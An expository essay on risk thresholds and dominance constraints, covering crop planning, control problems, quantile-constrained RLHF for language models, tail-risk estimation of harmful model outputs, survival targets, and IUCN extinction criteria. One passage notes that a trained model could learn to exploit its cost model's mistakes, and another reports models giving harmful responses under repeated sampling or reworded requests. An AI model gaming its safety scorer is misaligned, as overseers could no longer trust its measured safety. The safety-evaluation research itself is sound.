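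E[u(A)] = ∫ u(Q_A(q)) dq ≥ ∫ u(Q_B(q)) dq = E[u(B)],

where Q_A(q) is the q quantile of A. It makes no difference whether u is cautious, reckless or a step function.

No weaker condition would satisfy everyone, because if A were less likely than B to reach some level, a person who cared only about reaching that level would prefer B.

The lottery is a device for the proof, though, and real weather need not pair the plans' outcomes in this way. Barley might have its worst year in the same weather that gives the old crop its best. Dominance means that barley has better odds of reaching each harvest level, but barley may still yield less than the old crop in some years.

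Dominance is an envelope in which the benchmark sets the required probability at each level. The village therefore does not have to choose thresholds one at a time, but it must choose the benchmark, and that choice can matter just as much. A planner who uses the status quo as the benchmark accepts its existing risks. If the old crop had brought famine one year in ten, a new crop that did the same could pass.

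A benchmark can also demand too much of the best outcomes. If the village used squash as its benchmark, barley and wheat would both fail, because neither can match squash's 10% chance of 360 tonnes. It would be strange for a safety requirement to rule out the crops that never bring famine because they lack a rare bumper harvest.

### Dominance for people who dislike risk

Second-order stochastic dominance avoids this problem because it is a weaker condition. A plan meets it if, for every fraction p, the plan's average outcome over the worst p of the probability is at least as high as the benchmark's. Equivalently, everyone who prefers more to less and is risk-averse or risk-neutral considers the plan at least as good as the benchmark.

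| Crop | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 25% | Average of worst 50% | Average of all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 90 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Wheat | 50 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Squash | 0 | 48 | 64 | 100 |

At every fraction, barley dominates wheat and wheat dominates squash, although only narrowly at 25%. With squash as the benchmark, barley and wheat are now both acceptable, because a rare harvest of 360 tonnes no longer makes up for a famine.

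Second-order dominance can conflict with a threshold. Squash meets a requirement of an 85% chance of at least 60 tonnes and wheat does not, although every risk-averse maximizer of expected utility prefers wheat or is indifferent. Under the threshold, wheat's poor years of 50 tonnes are failures as serious as squash's years of nothing. That makes sense if people starve at 59 tonnes but not at 60. If hunger worsens gradually as the harvest falls, second-order dominance is a better standard.

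First-order and second-order dominance also give different results for diversification. Suppose the bank in the earlier lending example takes a loan of 200 to one borrower as its benchmark. Splitting the money between two borrowers makes the bank more likely to lose something, so the split fails the first-order test. It passes the second-order test because the average loss is the same and a total loss is much rarer.

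A Lagrange multiplier measures how much the best achievable result would improve if a constraint were relaxed slightly. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński proved that the multiplier for a second-order dominance constraint takes the form of a concave, non-decreasing utility function, the kind that a risk-averse person has. Under suitable conditions, the best plan that meets the constraint therefore also maximizes the original objective plus the expectation of some such utility.

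This does not contradict the coin-toss result, because the utility function depends on which plans are available and may change when a new one is added, even though the benchmark stays the same. The best plan may also only tie with another for the highest score, as in the coin example. The utility function describes the solution to a particular problem, but it cannot replace the constraint in every problem.

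### One limit or two in a control problem

*Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (Cannon, 2017) directly compares one threshold with two in a simulated control problem. The system has six state variables and one control input. The controller has ten steps to bring the system close to a target state, but does not know exactly how the system responds. Guaranteeing a maximum distance from the target in every possible case would be feasible in principle, but would take about 10^36 constraints.

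Cannon instead fixed the probability of missing by more than some distance and optimized that distance, much as in Kataoka's rule, while also penalizing control effort. He compared a limit of 0.005 on this probability, a limit of 0.2, and both limits together. Under the 0.005 limit, the controller keeps the miss within the optimized distance in 99.5% of cases, whereas the 0.2 limit requires this in only 80% of cases and so allows a shorter distance.

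The 0.2 limit alone made the most common miss smaller than the 0.005 limit did, but it made large misses more likely. Adding the 0.2 limit to the 0.005 limit also made the most common miss smaller, and it only slightly increased the distance that covered 99.5% of cases.

Part of the difference may come from the weights, because Cannon gave the 80% distance ten times the weight of the 99.5% distance when he used both, but gave a lone limit a weight of one. The example also covers only one simulated system. But it does show that a planner can shape two parts of a distribution separately, which isn't possible by tightening or loosening one limit.

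The second limit increased the computation. In each trial, Cannon's method solves the problem for a small number of randomly sampled systems, then counts how often the solution misses its distance across 65,000 samples. To have at least a 90% chance of finding a solution whose failure rate is in the acceptable range, the method needs 5 trials for the 0.005 limit alone and 44 for the 0.2 limit alone. It needs 117 for both limits together, because a solution must fall within both ranges and the method guarantees only a 2% chance of this in each trial.

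### Quantile and dominance constraints in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to increase its average reward. A variant called Safe RLHF trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

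A limit on the average can allow rare but very harmful responses. Suppose the limit on a model's average harm score is −10, where lower scores are better, and its responses score −12 in 99% of cases and +100 in 1%. The average is −10.88, so the model passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high confidence, but the limit still applies to the average, so a model like this one could still pass.

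*Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that constraints on expectations are ineffective at keeping a system safe with high probability. Its method constrains a quantile instead and uses samples to estimate how changes to the system would move that quantile.

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies quantile constraints to language models with a method called Quantile-Guided Alignment. Users choose which quantiles to improve, on one or more measures of quality, and the method adds terms to the reward to enforce those choices. One simple way to make at least 95% of responses score above some level is to add a bonus to the reward for each response that does, and raise the bonus until the requirement holds. In the paper's experiments on conversation and code generation, the method significantly improved the targeted tails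 while maintaining overall performance.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go from selected quantiles to the whole distribution. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the costs of the model in training with those of a reference model. In principle, the new model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any level of cost. Few pairs of distributions meet such a strict condition, so RAD uses a softer one:

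∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_new are the cost quantiles of the two models and κ is the required improvement. The left side adds up the improvement at every quantile where the new model has the lower cost.

This condition is considerably weaker than dominance because it ignores the quantiles at which the new model is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's responses have a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and +200 in 10%. The total improvement is 18, which satisfies the condition if κ is 10, even though one response in ten is far more harmful and the average cost has risen to +2. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on how much worse the new model is at other quantiles. They report that this gap typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not require it to.

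RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. Weighting all quantiles equally corresponds to the mean, weighting a single quantile corresponds to value at risk, and weighting only the worst cases, all equally, corresponds to expected shortfall. Other weightings rise more gradually towards the tail.

Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on example responses to create the reference model. They then trained seven versions of RAD and a Safe RLHF baseline with the same reward and cost models. The same cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe. In a second test, GPT-4o-mini compared the models' responses to harmful prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

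| RAD weighting | Safe responses, with standard deviation over three runs | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quantiles equally | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One quantile (value at risk) | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst cases only (expected shortfall) | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
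| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Five of the seven versions gave a higher proportion of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The two exceptions were the version with equal weights, which comes closest to a constraint on the average, and the version with a single quantile, which comes closest to a single threshold. This pattern matches what the theory would suggest, but it is suggestive at best because the results of both versions varied widely over only three runs.

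The expected-shortfall version gives clearer evidence that constraining the tail makes a difference. Compared with Safe RLHF, its cost was lower in the worst cases but higher on average, and both differences were large relative to the variation between runs. A developer who looked only at averages would have preferred the Safe RLHF model. However, the reward model more often than not rated the expected-shortfall version's responses as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. The single-quantile and linear versions were also rated less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the other four were about as helpful.

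The cost model that scored safety had also guided the training, so a trained model could have learned to exploit its mistakes. HarmBench is a better check because its judge was independent. Five versions won more often than they lost on HarmBench, but most margins were small compared with the variation between runs. The gain over the reference model was much more robust, since every version of RAD won at least 67% of those comparisons and Safe RLHF won 68%.

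The strictness of a dominance constraint also depends on the benchmark. Nearly half of the reference model's responses were unsafe, so matching it would do little to ensure safety. Most of the strictness came from the required margin, κ, which Chittepu and colleagues set at 10. They set the average-cost limit for Safe RLHF at −10 to match, since the reference model's average cost was about 0. Using a dominance constraint with a margin therefore still involves choosing a number.

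### What samples can show about rare failures

All of these methods estimate probabilities from samples, so they need a very large number of samples when the risk allowance is tiny. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when n is 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

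Occasional failures in the sample make the task harder. To support a failure rate of at most 0.5%, Cannon required no more than 214 failures in 65,000 samples, or 0.33%. This margin reduces the odds of error to around one in a billion. That figure depends on the samples coming from the right distribution, which Cannon could ensure because he had defined the uncertainty himself.

Tests of language models often use only one response to each prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, examined what this misses by giving 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They recorded each model's most predictable response to each request, then sampled another 10,000 responses with more variation.

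| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful response has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so the last column does not mean that 74% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were harmful. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would meet many plausible risk allowances for a single conversation, but a million such requests a day would produce about 100 harmful responses.

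Angell and colleagues also tested importance sampling, which can estimate these rates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful response 2,000 times as often as the original. Each occurrence then counts as 1/2,000 of a response. If 20% of the altered model's responses are harmful and all carry this weight, 500 samples will contain about 100 of them, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful responses.

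The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues checked them against 10,000 direct samples per request, so the comparison provides little evidence of accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000. The correction also has to cover every kind of harmful response that the original model can give. If the altered model hardly ever produces one of them, a modest sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

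*predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a forum post, proposes estimating failure rates by extrapolation. The method measures the failure rate in blends of the original model and one that fails more often, then extends the trend back to the original. According to the post, this trend is an empirical regularity that may not hold in other settings. Such an extrapolation can suggest that a failure rate is very low, but it is weaker evidence than a direct count.

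Developers can also obtain formal guarantees about the tail. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calibrates automatic scores of harmfulness against human judgments. The method can then keep a chosen weighted average of the loss quantiles, such as expected shortfall, below a set limit with high confidence. As with most conformal methods, the guarantee requires calibration data that are representative of the cases in which the model will later be used.

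That condition is hard to meet when users can phrase a request in so many ways. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They had some success using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to predict the average and worst risks for new requests from those measured on a test set. But a request that passes at 1 in 100,000 may fail at 1 in 1,000 after a user rewords it, and sampling the original wording more would never reveal this.

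## Survival targets at several time horizons

When the outcome is how long a civilization or a species lasts, the levels in a set of thresholds are dates, as in the pair of targets for 100 and 1,000 years. Unlike a failed harvest, a failure to survive is permanent. A village can recover from a famine in year 10 and do well in year 50, but a species that is extinct in year 10 stays extinct.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

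The survival curve S(t) gives the probability of surviving past time t. It starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The hazard rate h(t) is the risk of failure per unit of time at t, given survival until then. The overall chance of failing at around t is the downward slope of the curve, −S′(t). Dividing by the chance of having survived that long gives

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t).

The right-hand side is also the slope of −ln S(t), so adding up the hazard from the start gives −ln S(t). Rearranging this recovers the survival curve:

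S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The integral is the total hazard up to time t, which can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A total hazard of 1 leaves a 36.8% chance of survival.

Total hazards are convenient because they can be added, whereas survival probabilities have to be multiplied. A survival target of p allows a total hazard of −ln p, which is 0.0101 for 99%, 0.0513 for 95% and 0.105 for 90%. For small risks, the hazard almost equals the probability of failure, so a 1% risk per century is a hazard of about 0.010 per century.

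### 99% over 100 years and 95% over 1,000

A civilization that keeps its risk at 1% per century meets the 99% target in every century taken separately, but its chance of surviving ten such centuries is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. The resulting 9.6% risk of failure is almost twice what the 1,000-year target permits.

A plan that uses its whole hazard allowance for the first century has 0.0513 − 0.0101 = 0.0412 left for the next nine centuries, an average of 0.46% per century. Its average hazard must therefore fall by more than half after year 100.

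| Plan | Risk in first century | Risk in each later century | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 90.4% | No |
| Safer later | 1% | 0.46% | 99% | 95.0% | Yes |
| Steady at 0.51% | 0.51% | 0.51% | 99.5% | 95.0% | Yes |
| Dangerous start | 3% | 0.1% | 97% | 96.1% | No |

The last plan gives the best chance of surviving 1,000 years, but the 100-year target rules it out. Someone who cared only about the long run would object. One answer is that people alive now have a special claim to protection. Another is that the planner has much better evidence about the next 100 years than about the 900 after that. A plan that accepts a 3% risk now in return for safety later depends on a forecast that nobody can check in time.

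### Postponing a danger until after the date

A survival target with a single date encourages a planner to postpone dangers until just after that date. Suppose a civilization has a stockpile of weapons that could destroy it. Dismantling the weapons now carries a 2% risk of disaster and removes the danger for good. Sealing them in vaults carries a 0.5% risk in the first century and a 30% risk in the second, when the vaults fail.

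| Plan | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 98% | 98% |
| Seal in vaults | 99.5% | 69.7% |

If the only target is a 99% chance of surviving 100 years, the planner has to seal the weapons. Maximizing that chance leads to the same choice, so the problem comes from using a single date, not from satisficing.

Adding a target of 95% survival over 1,000 years rules out the vaults, but dismantling the weapons now still fails the 100-year target. The planner must either relax the 100-year target or find a third plan, such as sealing the weapons for 50 years while engineers develop a safer way to dismantle them.

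With two dates, a plan can still postpone risk until just after the first. Between year 100 and year 1,000 the targets require only that survival stay above 95%, so a plan could take four percentage points of extra risk in year 101. More dates, or a continuous curve of required survival, would prevent this. But the targets don't limit risk after the last date, so a plan that meets the 1,000-year target may still lead to certain destruction in year 1,001.

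### Targets with no last date

A target can instead cover all future time. A permanent 90% target requires at least a 90% chance that failure never happens, so the total future hazard must be at most 0.105.

No constant positive hazard can meet such a target, because the cumulative hazard eventually exceeds any limit. At a hazard of one in a million per century, the probability of survival falls below 90% after about 10.5 million years and below 50% after about 69 million. The hazard must therefore fall towards zero fast enough to keep its total over all time within the limit set by the target.

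| Hazard in century n | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 100,000 years | Permanent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5% divided by n | 86.4% | 68.8% | 0% |
| 5% divided by n² | 92.5% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 5%, then halving every century | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The second row shows that survival can fall towards zero even when the hazard falls steadily, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. Survival drops to 50% after about 59 million years, when the hazard is already below one in ten million per century.

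Spreading out is one way the hazard could fall fast enough. Suppose a civilization starts with one settlement and adds another each century. Each settlement has an independent 1% chance of destruction per century, and the survivors rebuild any that are lost. The chance of losing all of them at once is 1% in the first century, 0.01% in the second and 0.0001% in the third, so the chance of permanent survival is about 99%. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If a shared danger also had a 0.01% chance per century of destroying every settlement at once, the chance of survival would fall below 90% after about 95,000 years.

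A planner can also bound the lifetime risk without forecasting every century's hazard by using a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose a danger score is never negative and equals 1 if catastrophe occurs. If the score is a supermartingale and starts at 0.1, the probability that catastrophe ever occurs is at most 10%.

We can show this by freezing the score at 1 when catastrophe happens. The expected score at any later date is then at least the probability that catastrophe has happened by that date, because the score is 1 in those cases and at least 0 in the others. The expected score can never rise above its starting value of 0.1, so this probability can't exceed 0.1 either. Since this holds for every date, the probability that catastrophe ever happens is also at most 0.1.

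The bound allows a large risk now if taking it reduces later risk enough. With a score of 0.1, the planner can accept a 5% risk of catastrophe this century if the score falls to 0.053 upon survival, since 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.1. The planner doesn't have to assume that the risks in different centuries are independent. However, it is difficult to find a score that has the required property. The probability of eventual catastrophe is one such score, but a planner who already knew it would not need the bound.

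### When the risk is constant but unknown

The 90.4% figure assumes a known risk of 1% per century. If the risk is constant but unknown, the same 99% chance of surviving the first century can imply a much better chance of surviving many more centuries than a known risk would.

The simplest case is a planner who knows nothing about the risk r per century and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of surviving n centuries is then

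∫ (1 − r)^n dr = 1/(n + 1), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

A civilization's risk of failure is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if it survives the first, and 1/(n + 1) in the nth if it survives until then. Its probability of surviving ten centuries is 9.1%, compared with 0.1% if the risk were known to be 50% per century.

The hazard in this model falls over time, although no civilization becomes safer. A civilization with a high risk probably fails early, so one that has survived for a long time probably had a low risk all along.

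Treating every possible chance of surviving a century as equally likely is far too pessimistic for humanity, which has already survived about 3,000 centuries. Updating on that record gives a 99.97% chance of surviving the next century and a 99.7% chance of surviving the next ten, which easily meets both targets. But the calculation assumes that the risk has not changed, and for most of that time nobody could build a nuclear weapon or engineer a virus. It also does not correct for a selection effect, since only survivors can do the calculation.

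Three models show how much the conversion can vary even when they agree about the first century.

| Belief about a constant risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% per century | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| Average hazard of 1.01% per century, with low values more likely than high ones (an exponential distribution) | 99% | 90.8% | 49.7% | 9.0% |
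| 90% chance of no risk, 10% chance of a 10% risk per century | 99% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If the risk per century is constant but uncertain, long-run survival is at least as likely as it would be if the risk were known to equal its average. If the chance of surviving the first century is 99%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years can therefore be anywhere from 90.4% to 99%. If the risk can rise over time, the chance of surviving 1,000 years could be as low as zero. A planner with a good estimate for 100 years still doesn't know whether a plan meets the 1,000-year target.

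The last row of the table also shows why permanent targets need caution. The plan meets a permanent 90% target only because the planner is 90% sure that there is no risk at all. If even a tiny risk remained in those cases, the probability of permanent survival would be zero.

### Minimum viable populations

Conservation biologists have used survival targets since at least 1981, when Mark Shaffer defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011, *Minimum viable populations*). The population has to survive chance variation in births and deaths, good and bad years, genetic problems such as inbreeding, and natural catastrophes.

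The definition turns a survival target into a number of animals or plants. Biologists usually find this number with population viability analysis. They estimate birth and death rates and how much these vary, then simulate the population many times with random events and count how often it dies out. They repeat the simulations with different starting sizes until they find the smallest that meets the target.

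Shaffer chose the percentage and the period "tentatively and arbitrarily", and recognized that the choice should involve society as well as scientists. Biologists later most often chose a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years. If the annual risk is constant, Shaffer's target permits a risk of about 0.001% a year, while a 5% risk permits 0.05% a year over 100 years and 0.1% a year over 50. Although a 95% chance of survival sounds close to 99%, the later targets therefore permit an annual risk 50 to 100 times higher than Shaffer's.

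How much this changes the required population depends on the model. In the simplest model the US National Academies describe, resources are so scarce that births only just balance deaths, and a population of N lasts N generations on average. If the risk of extinction in each generation is also roughly constant, a population needs about 4,000 individuals for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, and about 780 for a 95% chance.

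A survival target can also be set in generations, which makes its length in years depend on the species. *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* (2003) required a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations for each of 102 species. Forty generations is 40 years for an animal with a one-year generation and 1,000 years for one with a 25-year generation. The average minimum viable population, adjusted for the length of the underlying studies, was about 7,300 adults.

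Some conservationists went further and proposed 5,000 adults as a minimum for every species. Flather and colleagues reject this. They calculated an uncertainty range for each of the 102 adjusted estimates, and 5,000 lay outside the range for 60% of the species. Across all species, the ranges ran from 425 to 54,712.

Short studies tend to miss the worst years and so make populations look safer than they are. The 2003 study corrected for this by extending the trend across species to 40 generations of data, but only two of the 102 species had data for more than 15 generations. Flather and colleagues' criticism of this correction matters for any long-range target. They conclude that biologists should use these models mainly to compare risks and should forecast only over short periods.

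Longer periods can also bring in dangers that hardly matter over shorter ones. CITES's *Background to IUCN's system for classifying threatened species* (2000), a paper for the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species, gives rough genetic minimums for a species' effective population, which is usually only 10% to 20% of the actual one. Avoiding the harm from inbreeding over hundreds of years takes at least 50. Keeping most of the variation that lets a species adapt over thousands of years takes at least 5,000, and preventing a slow build-up of mildly harmful mutations over tens of thousands of years takes 10,000 to 100,000. Extrapolating a 100-year risk to 10,000 years would therefore miss the slower dangers.

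### Extinction risk on the Red List

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) is the best-known classification of threatened species. Its present system grew out of a 1991 proposal by Georgina Mace and Russell Lande, who defined three categories of threat by the probability of extinction within a stated time. More serious categories required a higher probability of extinction within a shorter time.

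These probabilities remain in the current rules as criterion E, one of five criteria (IUCN, 2012). The other four concern rapid decline, a small range, a small and declining population, and a very small population. A species needs to meet only one criterion to qualify for a category.

| Category | Probability of extinction in the wild | Annual risk, short generations | Annual risk, 20-year generations |
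|---|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | At least 50% within 10 years or three generations | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Endangered | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations | 1.1% | 0.22% |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% within 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Where the rule gives a period in both years and generations, assessors use whichever is longer, up to 100 years. If annual risk is constant over each period, the annual risk at the Critically Endangered threshold is about 64 times that at the Vulnerable threshold for a short-lived species. Above a generation length of about 33 years, all three categories use the full 100 years, so the ratio falls to less than seven.

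*Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Red List scales periods of decline by generation length. Habitat loss or hunting can reduce a long-lived species as fast as a short-lived one, but the long-lived species recovers much more slowly, so measuring decline over a fixed number of years would understate its risk.

Criterion E uses its horizons differently from the pair of targets for a civilization. A species with less than a 10% chance of extinction within 100 years also has less than a 20% chance within 20 years and less than a 50% chance within 10. So the 100-year threshold alone determines whether a species is threatened under this criterion, and the other two only indicate how urgent the threat is. The 99% survival target for a civilization over the same 100 years is ten times as strict.

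The CITES paper, which IUCN prepared, gives an example in which annual rates would be misleading. A species lives in a single forest and cannot move, and a logging company has bought the right to clear the whole forest within 20 years. The species is certainly Endangered, but it is Critically Endangered only if there is at least a 50% chance that the company clears the critical areas in the first ten years. If the company starts outside those areas, the species could be quite safe for the first decade and still be extinct by the end of the second.

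IUCN acknowledges that it set its numbers through wide consultation, at levels that people generally judged appropriate, "even if no formal justification for these values exists". It originally used a five-year period for the most serious category, but doubled it to ten years because five seemed too short to match the other criteria. This change halved the total hazard per year from 13.9% to 6.9%.

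IUCN also changed the role of the probabilities. Mace and Lande had used them to define the categories, with population sizes and rates of decline as approximate signs of the same risk. IUCN made the probabilities one criterion among five, because it would have been difficult to show that the other criteria matched them. The CITES paper says that the proportion of species going extinct should correspond generally to the figures in criterion E, but that nobody can show this.

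By 2000, assessors had very rarely used population viability analysis for the Red List, and the paper supports this practice. The results can depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs, such as how often catastrophes happen. Modellers also tend to assume favourable values when information is missing. The paper recommends criterion E for simple and explicit calculations, such as the forest calculation.

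By 2025 assessors had classified 172,620 species, 48,646 of them as threatened. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that listing a species can prompt people to save it, so counting later extinctions is not a fair test of the criteria. In another test, assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, using data from before one species in each pair went extinct. They correctly put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, although different assessors often interpreted the same evidence differently. In simulations, the criteria also identified species at risk long before they went extinct. This is good evidence that the Red List puts species in roughly the right order of risk, but much weaker evidence that the risks are close to 50%, 20% and 10%.

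The thresholds have not changed since 2001. Akçakaya and colleagues argue that any revision should keep the overall level of risk in each category about the same, so that people can follow trends over time. This is a reason to keep a widely used threshold, regardless of why it was chosen. A later section discusses whether such thresholds are arbitrary.

### What counts as survival

Criterion E refers to extinction in the wild, so a species that lives on only in zoos counts as a failure. A target for humanity also needs a definition of survival, and Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "humans still exist" is a poor one.

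Human extinction is inevitable, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. A permanent 90% target is therefore impossible to meet if taken literally. The catastrophe would be premature extinction, so a target needs an end date, even if it is billions of years away.

The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster. Humans might evolve into another species, or give way to successors that are just as intelligent and sentient. They might also leave Earth and flourish on other planets. Greaves therefore defines the disaster as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The difference hardly matters over 100 years, but over a million years a target that required *Homo sapiens* to survive could rule out a very good future.

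That definition still counts some terrible futures as survival. Greaves mentions a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level for ever, a permanent totalitarian government, and climate change that greatly reduces the number of people Earth can support. A planner who wanted to exclude these could define failure as any event that destroys a large part of the value of humanity's future.

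But nobody could then draw the survival curve with confidence, even afterwards. If a dictatorship takes over the world in year 90, an observer in year 100 cannot tell whether the target was met, because that depends on whether the dictatorship lasts. Greaves suggests defining a catastrophe by the loss of expected value instead, which people could judge at the time. That would bring expected value back into a rule meant to avoid it, and Wilkinson worries that the expected value of the future may not exist.

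Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) shows how much can depend on the bad futures. In his model, humanity has a 1% chance of extinction in the next century, which exactly meets the 99% survival target. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery that is as bad as the happiness is good. Nearly all the remaining probability is on a mediocre future.

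A donor can reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which makes each of the other futures more likely in proportion. In expectation, this is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

The answer changes if the donor gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose the donor squares the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome. The weight of the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, while the weight of the miserable future doubles to 1 in 5 million. The miserable future then gets 2,000 times the weight of the happy one, and given the values Pettigrew assumes, the donor does better by increasing the risk of extinction than by reducing it. Pettigrew expects many readers to think this result refutes the assumptions about value that lead to it, but he takes no position himself.

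A survival target instead rules out the donation that hastens extinction, since that would lower the probability of survival to just below 99%, and permits both the donation that delays extinction and doing nothing. This is only because a billion years of misery counts as a success under the target.

Misery needs a separate threshold from extinction, with a much smaller risk allowance. If the planner counted both as the same failure, a plan that cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point and raised the risk of lasting misery by the same amount would look no worse than making no change, although on Pettigrew's values it would be a terrible exchange. The allowance for misery needs to be somewhat above today's risk of 1 in 10 million, because in Pettigrew's model anything that makes extinction less likely also makes misery slightly more likely. If the limit were exactly today's risk,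 the planner could not make extinction less likely without also improving the surviving futures.

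## Probability constraints across a sequence of decisions

A civilization with a survival target for the next 1,000 years will revise its plans many times. Researchers usually model repeated choices as Markov decision processes. At each step, an agent observes the current state, picks an action and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step may also bring a reward or a penalty. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

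An agent that has to reach a certain total reward with a certain probability must keep track of what it has already collected, because its best action depends on how much is still missing. An agent that maximizes its average total reward can ignore past rewards, because its next action cannot change them.

### Keeping a running total

Suppose the village needs 200 tonnes of grain over three seasons and can store whatever it harvests. Each season it plants either a safe crop, which always yields 50 tonnes, or a risky crop, which yields 100 tonnes or nothing with equal probability. Three safe harvests give only 150 tonnes, so the village must plant the risky crop at least once. If it chooses all three crops in advance, its chance of success is at most 50%.

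The village can do better by working backwards from the last season. The table gives the village's highest possible chance of success for each amount still needed.

| Grain still needed | One season left | Two seasons left | Three seasons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 tonnes | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 tonnes | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 200 tonnes | 0% | 25% | 62.5% |

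The best policy starts with the risky crop. If the harvest is good, the village needs only 100 tonnes more and plants the safe crop twice. If it fails, the village plants the risky crop twice more and needs both harvests to be good. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%. The village can therefore meet a requirement of at least a 60% chance of success, but only if its choice of crop depends on its running total.

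Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add such a total to the state and call it the agent's stock. If the agent needs a total of x, the stock starts at −x and changes at each step according to

c′ = (c + r) / γ,

where c is the old stock, c′ the new one, r the latest reward and γ the discount factor. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, γ is 1 and the stock is a simple sum. The village's stock starts at −200, and the village succeeds if it ends at zero or above. If later rewards count for less, dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as the next reward.

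Working backwards in this way is called dynamic programming. The ordinary version stores the expected future reward for each state, while the distributional version stores the whole distribution of future rewards for each combination of state and stock. In each round, the algorithm combines each available action's immediate reward with the distribution stored for the next state, adds the stock, and keeps the action whose resulting distribution scores best. If the task lasts at most n steps, n rounds are enough to find an optimal policy.

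Without the stock, dynamic programming can optimize only utilities that are linear or exponential in the total reward. Adding the stock lets it optimize any expected utility, including the chance of reaching a threshold, when the task has a fixed length and no discounting. A designer can also change the threshold without training a new agent. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to aim for various final scores in the video game Pong, depending on its starting stock.

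The guarantee for thresholds does not extend to discounted tasks with no fixed end. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, and its goal is to maximize the chance that its total discounted reward is above zero. Delaying the reward by one more step doesn't lower that chance, because the discounted reward is still above zero. The algorithm can therefore settle on a policy of waiting forever, which earns nothing.

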